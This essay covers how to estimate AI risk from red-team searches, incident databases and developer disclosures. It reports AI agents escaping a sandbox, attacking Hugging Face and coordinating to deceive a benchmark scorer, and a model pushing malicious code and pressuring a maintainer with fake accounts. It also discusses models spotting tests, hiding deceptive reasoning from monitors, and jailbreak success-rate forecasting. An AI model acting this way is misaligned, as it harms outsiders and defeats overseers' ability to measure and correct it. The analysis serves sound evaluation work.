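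Gray Swan partly closes the gap between searches and fixed tests by using attacks from its competitions in its own evaluations. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. These rates have a known denominator, but they measure resistance to a prepared set of attacks, which may differ from what a new search would find. If the competition and the benchmark use some of the same attacks, they share errors, and an assessor should not count them as independent sources.

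### Forecasting from a limited search

A red team can make thousands of attempts, but a released model may receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a larger set. They convert each probability *p* to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that the share of queries scoring above ψ follows

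$$\log(\text{share above }\psi) = a\psi + b$$

at the high end. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent in the worst query's probability by about the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.8}$, or one in 60, for 100,000.

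When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all their evaluation sizes, 72% were. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.3% would be consistent with a true risk either above or below a developer's limit of 1%.

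They also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive AI red-teamer. This method chose the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two actually differed by more than a factor of 100. All these results assume that attackers do not adapt and that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. These assumptions are least likely to hold for determined attackers.

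Estimating a very small probability normally takes many samples. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws answers from a modified process that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each answer to correct for the change. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the modified process gives one in ten, 1,000 samples yield about 100 harmful answers instead of almost certainly none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines such estimates with forecasts for unseen queries. Its test set had 7,725 queries, with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. Estimates from 30% of the queries reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The test may have been fairly easy, though, if paraphrases of the same query were in both parts.

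*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to change the model instead of the forecasting method. It repeatedly splits training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment, and fine-tunes agents so that the forecast from the small set predicts the worst case in the large one. An agent trained this way could still be dangerous, but the assessor would have a better estimate of how dangerous.

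Another approach is to forecast how the success rate changes with effort. This requires knowing how much the break rate varies between requests, as well as its average. In Gray Swan's November challenge, the hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, with a break rate of 0.3% per attempt. If every harmful request had that chance of working, 1,000 attempts at one request would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If instead 0.3% of requests always worked and the rest never did, extra attempts would make no difference.

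Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each request and use one of its parameters, α, to predict the share of requests broken within *N* attempts from the share broken within *n*:

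$$\text{share}(N) \approx 1 - \big[1-\text{share}(n)\big]\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If attacks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts success on 80% within 1,000. On 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two models and two AI judges, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A method that treated each request's observed success rate as exact had an error of 12.04 points. One attacker was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a red-team exercise with few attempts may identify the wrong attack as the most serious.

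These were favourable conditions, because the two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are far from the current frontier and attacks succeeded on between 72% and 100% of requests within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, and warn that the fitted values apply only to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests. For one attacker against Llama, changing only the judge lowered the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 98% to 88%.

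Discovery curves estimate how many new kinds of failure further searching would reveal. An estimate by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a team has 200 findings and six of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. The formula assumes that the search continues in the same way, so a team that has just changed its methods may find new kinds much more often. The findings must also be sorted by kind, because a total such as 157,308 breaks doesn't show how many different weaknesses the testers found.

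### What would the next team find?

To calculate the prospective value of another exercise, the assessor has to simulate its report. Each simulation draws values for the team's skill, the hours it will work and θ, then generates the findings that would result. The regression described earlier can then estimate the exercise's value from the simulated reports. Skill is usually the hardest part to model, and it can determine whether the exercise has any value.

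In the first release example, θ has a 20% chance of being high, an unsafe release costs $100 million, and delay costs $10 million. If a strong team finds an average of four serious failures per 100 hours on a dangerous model and a weak team finds 0.4, then in 40 hours the strong team has an 80% chance of finding at least one and the weak team has a 15% chance. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the strong team's search is worth about $3.6 million and the weak team's is worth nothing.

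If the assessor thinks the team is equally likely to be strong or weak, the team's chance of finding a failure is 47%. A clean result is then not enough evidence to justify release, so hiring the team is worth nothing. Doubling its time from 40 to 80 hours raises the chance to 62% and the value to only about $0.3 million. But if the assessor could learn how good the team is before acting on its 40-hour result, the exercise would be worth $1.8 million on average. Testing the team with planted faults, or with an older model whose weaknesses are known, could therefore be a better use of money than more hours.

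Competition data can help estimate how skill varies, but participants have different incentives from contract teams. They choose how long to work and may give up on a difficult model or repeat an attack that earns prizes. Gray Swan hides the models' identities, which makes it harder to target a particular developer but doesn't ensure that each model gets equal effort. A contract team with access to the developer's staff may find failures that thousands of public participants would miss.

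### Discoveries outside the model

Some reports are important mainly because they describe a new kind of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. The following month, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

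An assessor whose statistical model covered only agents working alone would have had no variable for agents that organise themselves. The prospective value of a search is an average over the reports that the statistical model can generate. If the statistical model assigns zero probability to a kind of failure, none of those reports contains it, so the chance of discovering it adds nothing to that value.

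The retrospective value doesn't solve this problem, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The assessor has to add the new failure to the model and start again, perhaps using experiments such as Vaid's to estimate how cheating spreads. The assessor can then use the revised model to calculate the report's retrospective value. But the report's surprise ratio will understate how surprising the discovery was, because the revised model already allows for the failure.

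One partial solution is to include a category for failures that nobody has thought of. Suppose the assessor plans to release a model that has a 2% chance of such a failure, which would cost $100 million. If an open-ended search has a 25% chance of finding the failure, and delay would then cost $10 million, the search is worth 0.02 × 0.25 × $90 million = $450,000. If the chance of such a failure is 0.2%, the search is worth $45,000. Records of how often past exercises found something new could narrow this range, but not by much if there have been only a few exercises. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk for unknown failures. That may be sensible for a release decision, but it does not show how much to spend on searching.

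### What a report should record

Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* discusses reports that covert testers had obtained viable proposals for terrorist attacks from Claude and ChatGPT. The public accounts did not give the prompts, the scoring criteria, who judged the proposals viable or whether anyone had repeated the tests. An assessor could take such a finding as a reason to investigate but could not estimate a rate from it. To be usable in the analysis, a report should record at least:

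- the version of the AI model, its safeguards and the tools it could use;
- what counted as a failure, and whether the team decided this before testing;
- every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, and whether an attempt means a message, a conversation or a complete task;
- the order of the attempts, and which ones built on earlier successes or on other people's work;
- the number of testers, their experience and access, and the hours and money they spent;
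- why the team stopped;
- who judged the results, and how often each successful attack worked again;
- the kind and severity of each failure, and whether it was new to the team.

A developer can publish the counts, effort and judging rules without publishing a working attack. It can keep the prompts and transcripts confidential and share them with an assessor if necessary.

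## Incident records: counts with unknown reporting rates

Incident records contain only the harms that somebody noticed, linked to an AI system and reported, whereas a red team can log every attempt it makes. To estimate a rate of harm from incident counts, an assessor needs to know how much the systems were used and what share of incidents was recorded. Assessors often have only a rough estimate of use, and they usually don't know the share recorded.

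### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who submit news stories and documents, and on editors who search for more. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors exclude cases where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and normally exclude benchmark failures. They add later articles, lawsuits and recalls about the same event to the existing entry. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

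The OECD runs a much larger collection with little human input. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, which language models then classify. An "incident" involves actual harm, and a "hazard" could plausibly lead to harm. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026 and about 19,533 in early December. That is about 25 new entries a day, some fifteen times the AIID's recent pace.

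Much of the difference comes from what each collection counts. The OECD's hazards include a central bank's warning about cyber risks and the announcement of a data centre in space. Duplicates also inflate the total, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. On 1 December, one entry recorded a real attack on Canadian government networks and a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network as a single incident. Another entry that day covered the Canadian attack alone, so the attack was counted twice.

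MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that uses a language model to sort 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker contains the same incidents as AIID, an assessor should not treat it as a second source. The sorting also adds errors. In a pilot described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A target quantity that counts only "serious" incidents is subject to this disagreement.

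Developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, including cases that never reach the press, but their counts depend on how hard they look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the criteria in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures may change over time. It also warns of two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper says the second effect is probably much larger.

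Reporting rates also differ between kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single reportable event. Suppose 80% of robotaxi crashes reach a database but only 2% of dependency cases do. With 100 crashes and 1,000 dependency cases, the database will contain 80 crashes and 20 dependency cases, so crashes will look like the main problem.

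Comparisons between companies have similar problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's models also have unusually many users and attract a lot of press attention, so the finding doesn't show that they are unusually dangerous.

### What the law requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 similarly requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

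An amendment that took effect a few days earlier, on 27 July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it presumably has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The duty on general-purpose models does not depend on those rules.

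California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the law applies only to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similarly narrow RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

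These laws may be of little use to an outside assessor. Neither state's law requires public disclosure, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports sent to different parts of the EU system.

The scope of the EU reporting duty is also unsettled. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required OpenAI to file its report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission adopts a broader or narrower reading of the duty, the number of reports could change sharply with no change in harm.

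### Rate, exposure and reporting

The earlier observation model for incidents measured exposure in years. A more useful version measures it by how much people use the AI model:

$$N \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda \times E \times r)$$

Here *N* is the number of reports, λ is the number of incidents per million conversations, *E* is the exposure in millions of conversations, and *r* is the reporting rate, the share of incidents that reach the records. The logarithm of *r* is the source bias, $b_I$ in the earlier model.

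Suppose there are 40 reports from 10 million conversations. The true incident rate λ multiplied by the reporting rate *r* is then about 4 per million. If half of all incidents are reported, the true rate is about 8 per million, but if only one in twenty is reported, it is about 80 per million. More reports would give a more precise estimate of the product, but they could not separate λ from *r*.

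Exposure is rarely known exactly either. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when US users sought support. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories that described a general pattern left 1 case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of harmful conversations from usage figures and OpenAI's published data. This number rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which people sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, although the raw count of entries rose almost tenfold. The estimated levels are doubtful because OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to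 ordinary ones, including those on other companies' products. The downward trend is more credible, provided that these errors were about the same in both years.

### Why an audit can be worth more than extra reports

If exposure is known and the assessor has a flat prior on the logarithm of λ, meaning no other information about it, then the sampling variance of the log rate from the 40 reports is about 1/40, or 0.025. The assessor's best guess for the reporting rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so the 95% range runs from about 1.4% to 71%. This uncertainty about the reporting rate adds 1 to the variance.

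| Evidence | Sampling variance | Reporting variance | Total | 95% range for incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reports | 0.025 | 1 | 1.025 | 5.5 to 291 |
| 80 reports from twice the use | 0.013 | 1 | 1.013 | 5.6 to 287 |
| 40 reports and an audit | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.115 | 21 to 78 |

The audit in the last row checks how many incidents went unreported and reduces the standard deviation of the log reporting rate from 1 to 0.3. For simplicity, the table shows the case where the audit confirms the best guess of 10%. Under squared error, the audit's prospective value is 1.025 − 0.115 = 0.91. Doubling the reports is worth about 0.0125, so the audit is worth more than 70 times as much.

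The audit has this value only because the reports exist. Even if we know that one incident in ten reaches the records, we can't estimate the rate of harm without counting the records. The audit raises sampling variance's share of the total variance from about a fortieth to about a fifth, so extra reports become relatively more useful.

How large would such an audit have to be? Suppose the auditors find *m* incidents by some independent route and check how many were already in the records. The variance of their estimate of the log reporting rate is approximately

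$$\frac{1-r}{m\,r}$$

An audit costs more when under-reporting is worse, because it needs more incidents to reach the same precision. If *r* is 10%, a standard deviation of 0.3 requires about 100 incidents, of which around ten would already be in the records. If *r* is 50%, it requires about 11.

At a rate of 40 incidents per million conversations, auditors would also have to examine about 2.5 million randomly chosen conversations to find 100 incidents. This audit would measure the incident rate directly, so the public reports would add almost nothing for the system it covered. Its estimate of the reporting rate would be more useful for other systems or later years, if reporting there worked the same way. Auditors could avoid the random search by starting from insurance claims or customer complaints, but people who file a claim may also be more likely to contact a journalist.

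### When only the reporting changes

An assessor who assumes a constant reporting rate will mistake better reporting for more harm. An assessor could easily make this mistake with recent additions to the AIID. Atherton's roundup for November to January lists 108 new incidents, Atherton's next lists 109, and the roundup for May to July lists 148. If entries arrived independently at a constant average rate, a gap as large as that between 109 and 148 would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

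But during the latest period Atherton searched Kosovo's media for older cases that the international press had missed. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without them the total is 133, and a gap that large would occur about 12% of the time. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Atherton also searched Balkan sources in the previous quarter.

The effect on the influence measures can be large. Suppose the assessor expects 40 reports and gets 80, because a new online form has doubled the reporting rate while exposure and harm stayed the same. The assessor's model allows for real changes in the log incident rate with a variance of 0.05, and for sampling noise with a variance of 0.025. The count is higher than expected by log 2, or 0.69, which gives a surprise ratio of

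$$\frac{0.69^2}{0.05+0.025} = 6.4$$

A ratio this high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The estimated rate of harm rises by 59%, so the source appears both influential and surprising, as the NGO data in Ukraine did after a possible change of definition. If the model also lets the log reporting rate vary from year to year, with a variance of 0.3, the estimate rises by only 10% and the ratio falls to 1.3.

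The ratio is useful here because it prompts the assessor to check how reports were collected. It would not detect a gradual change. If reporting improved by 10% a year, each year's ratio would stay well below 1, yet after five years the count would be 61% higher. It would also not detect a doubling of harm that coincided with a halving of reporting, since the count would stay the same.

### Late, unattributed and missing cases

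Incidents can take years to enter a database. The AIID's additions for May to July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from June 2021 that police allegedly based on facial recognition. A recently released model will therefore look safer than it is. If the database holds 30% of the incidents it will eventually contain for that model, 12 entries imply a final total of about 40. The assessor can estimate that percentage from older models, but only if reporting speed has not changed since. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID totals for past years keep changing, so an analysis should also record the download date.

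Even a prompt report may not identify the AI model. At least ten titles among the May to July additions mention ChatGPT without a version, although a product can change greatly while keeping its name. Suppose a chatbot has 40 reports, of which 15 name version A, 5 name version B and 20 name neither. Version B could account for 5 to 25 of them. If users of both versions were equally likely to name their version, the best estimate would be 10. An assessor should include this uncertainty in the analysis instead of dropping the 20 unclear reports, which would halve each version's apparent rate.

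Near-misses are more common than serious harm, so they could provide more data. The AIID includes a near-miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Events of the second kind are just as relevant to an assessor who wants to know how often safeguards are needed, but they are found mainly in developers' and operators' logs. The assessor must also estimate how often a near-miss would turn into harm. For 200 near-misses, the expected number of harmful incidents is two if one in 100 causes harm, and 0.2 if one in 1,000 does.

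Catastrophes are harder to assess because the count is zero. If a Poisson process produces no events in *T* years, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*T* per year. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above 0.75 a year, even if people would certainly recognise a catastrophe as AI-related. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The models in use during those four years were also less capable than the one awaiting release. The flat prior in the audit example cannot be used here because, with no reports, the estimated log rate has no lower limit. The estimate then depends mostly on the prior and on the risk model that connects smaller incidents to larger ones.

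### Estimating what goes unreported

One method compares two databases. If database A has 120 incidents, database B has 80, and 24 appear in both, then A found 24 of B's 80, or 30%. If A was equally likely to find every incident, its 120 entries are 30% of the total, which must be about 400:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{120 \times 80}{24} = 400$$

Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them. The two databases must cover the same period and define an incident the same way, and being in one must not make an incident more likely to be in the other. The last condition fails badly for the AIID and the OECD monitor because both rely heavily on news stories.

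Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which the press covers 200. Each database independently picks up half of those 200 and none of the other 800. Each then has 100 incidents, with 50 in common, and the formula gives 200, which is the number the press covered, not the total. Using the MIT tracker would be even more misleading, because its complete overlap with the AIID would suggest that almost nothing was missing.

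Unrecognised duplicates cause the opposite error. If the analyst fails to match half of the 24 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 800. A third database can help reveal dependence between the other two, but adding more news-based collections cannot show how many incidents never reach the news. Comparing news reports with a source that collects cases in another way, such as hospital records, would be more informative.

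Developers' logs are the most promising source for such a comparison. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on X for AI scheming, concludes that the extent of under-reporting is impossible to determine without developers' internal monitoring data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends obtaining audit data by working with the organisations that use AI systems. But automated monitoring also misses incidents. If it mainly detects obvious ones, which users may also report more often, the audit will overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate the harm. The auditors could check for this by having people read a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag. A developer may also choose which logs to share.

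A reporting rate from another industry can serve as a starting value. Aviation defines incidents clearly, has a mature confidential reporting system and keeps good records of the number of flights. AI has no agreed definitions of an incident, and most of its users have no training in what to report, so its reporting rate is probably lower. Medicine may be a closer comparison, because doctors and patients often can't tell whether a drug caused a harm. Still, if a borrowed rate could be wrong by a factor of seven in either direction, its standard deviation on the log scale is about 1, the same as at the start of the audit example.

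When no good estimate of the reporting rate is available, the assessor can give a range for the number of incidents. Suppose two AI models have the same exposure, with 40 reports for one and 20 for the other, and each reporting rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The first model caused between 67 and 200 incidents and the second between 33 and 100. The ranges overlap, so the model with half as many reports could have caused more incidents.

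## When the model or its developer reacts to being measured

What an assessor measures can affect both an AI model's rate of harm and the evidence about that rate, whereas the number of people with HIV in Swaziland did not depend on which clinics Parsons and Bao chose to analyse. A model may behave better when its task looks like a test. Its developer chooses which results outsiders see, and can train the next model to do well on any test that becomes public.

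### A model that recognises the test

The earlier observation models allow a test to misrepresent real use only by a constant source bias. Test recognition breaks this assumption because newer AI models may recognise more tests than older ones did. Recognition need not involve awareness. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system need only act as if it could tell tests from real use, like the diesel cars in the Volkswagen scandal, whose software detected emissions tests.

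Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests, never fails those, and fails the others at its true rate *f*. Then

$$\text{observed failure rate} = (1-r)\, f$$

Two failures in 1,000 trials imply a true failure rate of 0.2% if the model never recognizes that it is being tested, and 2% if it recognizes 90% of tests and never fails those. If the assessor runs 10,000 trials and finds 20 failures, the observed rate is more precise, but both explanations still fit equally well. Incident counts have the same problem when users under-report. In both cases, data on the unknown factor becomes more valuable, whether that is how often the model recognizes tests or how often users report incidents.

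Suppose the assessor thinks recognition rates of zero and 90% are equally likely and knows nothing else about *f*. On the log scale, uncertainty about the recognition rate contributes a variance of 1.33, and sampling noise from two failures adds roughly 0.5. Running ten times as many trials would lower the total by about 0.45, while learning the recognition rate would lower it by 1.33. The assessor has to measure recognition accurately when it is common, because the true rate doubles from 2% to 4% if *r* is 95% instead of 90%.

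A good test can also become worthless for a release decision if models recognise it. Test A in the earlier example caught half of unsafe models and was worth $49,000. If half of the models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well, its catch rate falls to 25%. An alarm then raises the probability that a model is unsafe to 0.99%, just below the 1% at which delay becomes worthwhile.

### What AISI found

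The best current evidence comes from a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI hacking exercise with internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

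In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models for AISI on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
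|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also wrote much more often, in their reasoning during the exercise, that it might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to what people intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the drop.

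The formula implies that recognition would have to be almost total to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily hide most of the remaining risk. If Mythos 5.1 still had a true rate of 60%, it would need to recognise 99.5% of the exercises to attack in only 0.3% of them. Opus 5 would need to recognise 98%. If Opus 5 recognised 90%, its true rate would be 10%, a sixth of Mythos 5's but ten times the rate in the table. With no attacks in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on Opus 5.5's rate would be about 1%. If it recognised 90% of the exercises, only 30 of those runs would be informative and the limit would rise to 10%.

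Recognition is hard to measure. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, whereas its written reasoning showed unprompted recognition in only 2% of runs. The higher figure cannot be the *r* in the formula, because a model that behaved well in 45% of runs could have attacked in at most 55%, and Mythos 5 attacked in 60%. The question may have suggested the answer. The lower figure could be too low, since a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

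Some recognition makes a test look worse than real use. A model may attack because it treats the targets as simulated, so the formula needs a second failure rate, *g*, for recognised tests:

$$\text{observed failure rate} = (1-r)\, f + r\, g$$

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Because the other runs make up only 11%, its overall attack rate of 32% is compatible with any value of *f* from 0 to 100%. The researchers could examine those other runs separately, but there are only about 33 of them and they may differ in other ways.

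A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use contained such statements. They also replayed the incident in which Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated, using simulated tools and adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this comparison often showed the same inconsistency, though for some of them it nearly vanished when the researchers changed the question. An assessor should therefore treat a questionnaire about harmful conduct and a test of conduct as separate sources, each with its own biases.

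### Results that the developer chose to publish

When a developer decides what to disclose, the reader has two pieces of evidence: the result and the fact that the developer published it. Bayes' rule uses both:

$$P(\theta \mid y, \text{published}) \propto P(\theta)\, f(y\mid\theta)\, d(y,\theta)$$

Here *d* is the probability that the developer would publish the result *y* if the target quantity were θ. If the developer ran one known test and decided whether to publish based only on its result, *d* is the same for every θ and cancels. The reader can then interpret a published result without adjusting for the decision to publish, and needs to adjust only when the developer publishes nothing.

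The choice to publish a result matters more when it depends on other things the developer knows. In the first release example, a clean red-team result lowered the probability that θ is high from 20% to about 5%. Suppose developers publish a clean result 90% of the time when θ is high, to offset bad news in their private logs, but only 45% of the time when θ is low. The correct probability that θ is high after a published clean result is then 10%, and at that probability release and delay have the same expected loss.

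In theory, readers' suspicion of silence could force developers to disclose. Suppose risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer has a score it cannot falsify and wants readers to think its risk is low. If readers assume that silent developers have an average score of 50, everyone below 50 gains by publishing. Those still silent now average 75, so those below 75 publish too, and eventually only the worst stay silent.

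This no longer holds if readers don't know who ran the test. If only half of developers ran it, those that publish nothing have an average score of about 59. Developers that scored above 59 can then stay silent and pass for ones that never tested. 41% of the tested developers do so, and their average score is 79. Requiring developers to declare which tests they ran would prevent this without forcing anyone to publish results.

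Withheld evidence changed an assessment in METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

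METR gave no probabilities for before and after it saw the examples, so nobody can calculate the examples' retrospective value in squared error. The examples apparently did not change the overall verdict of low risk. If the loss function depended only on that verdict, their retrospective value would be zero, but it could be large for someone deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and did not redact it. Readers can give some weight to the fact that criticism appeared anyway, although they would not have known about a review the company blocked. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so the review and the report may share errors and belong in one group.

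METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), depended more heavily on evidence that readers could not see. The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. This reason is plausible, but the missing evidence is still not ignorable, because proof of unusually fast progress would be both more useful to competitors and more worrying to an assessor.

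Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought the speedup was further below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

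### Published tests and new versions

An assessor who uses a source's past influence to plan the next assessment assumes that the source's relationship to harm will stay the same. Publication can change that relationship even if no questions leak into the training data, because developers can choose training methods that improve the published score.

In the three-source example, the benchmark had an error variance of 1 and a prospective value of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for the red team. Suppose developers start training towards the benchmark and the assessor can't tell how much this has moved the score, which raises the benchmark's error variance to 4. Its prospective value falls to 0.20 and the red team's rises to 0.53, although nothing about the red team has changed. An assessor who relied on the old ranking would buy the benchmark even though the red team is now more valuable.

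Kovařík and colleagues collect cases in which a measurement became a target. Some smartphones use software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. Researchers tried to select against fast replication in digital organisms by checking for it in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. One model's written reasoning was a useful source until OpenAI trained against it by penalising deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour.

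Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a related effect in Mythos 5. All 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that help complete tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. They also note Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified.

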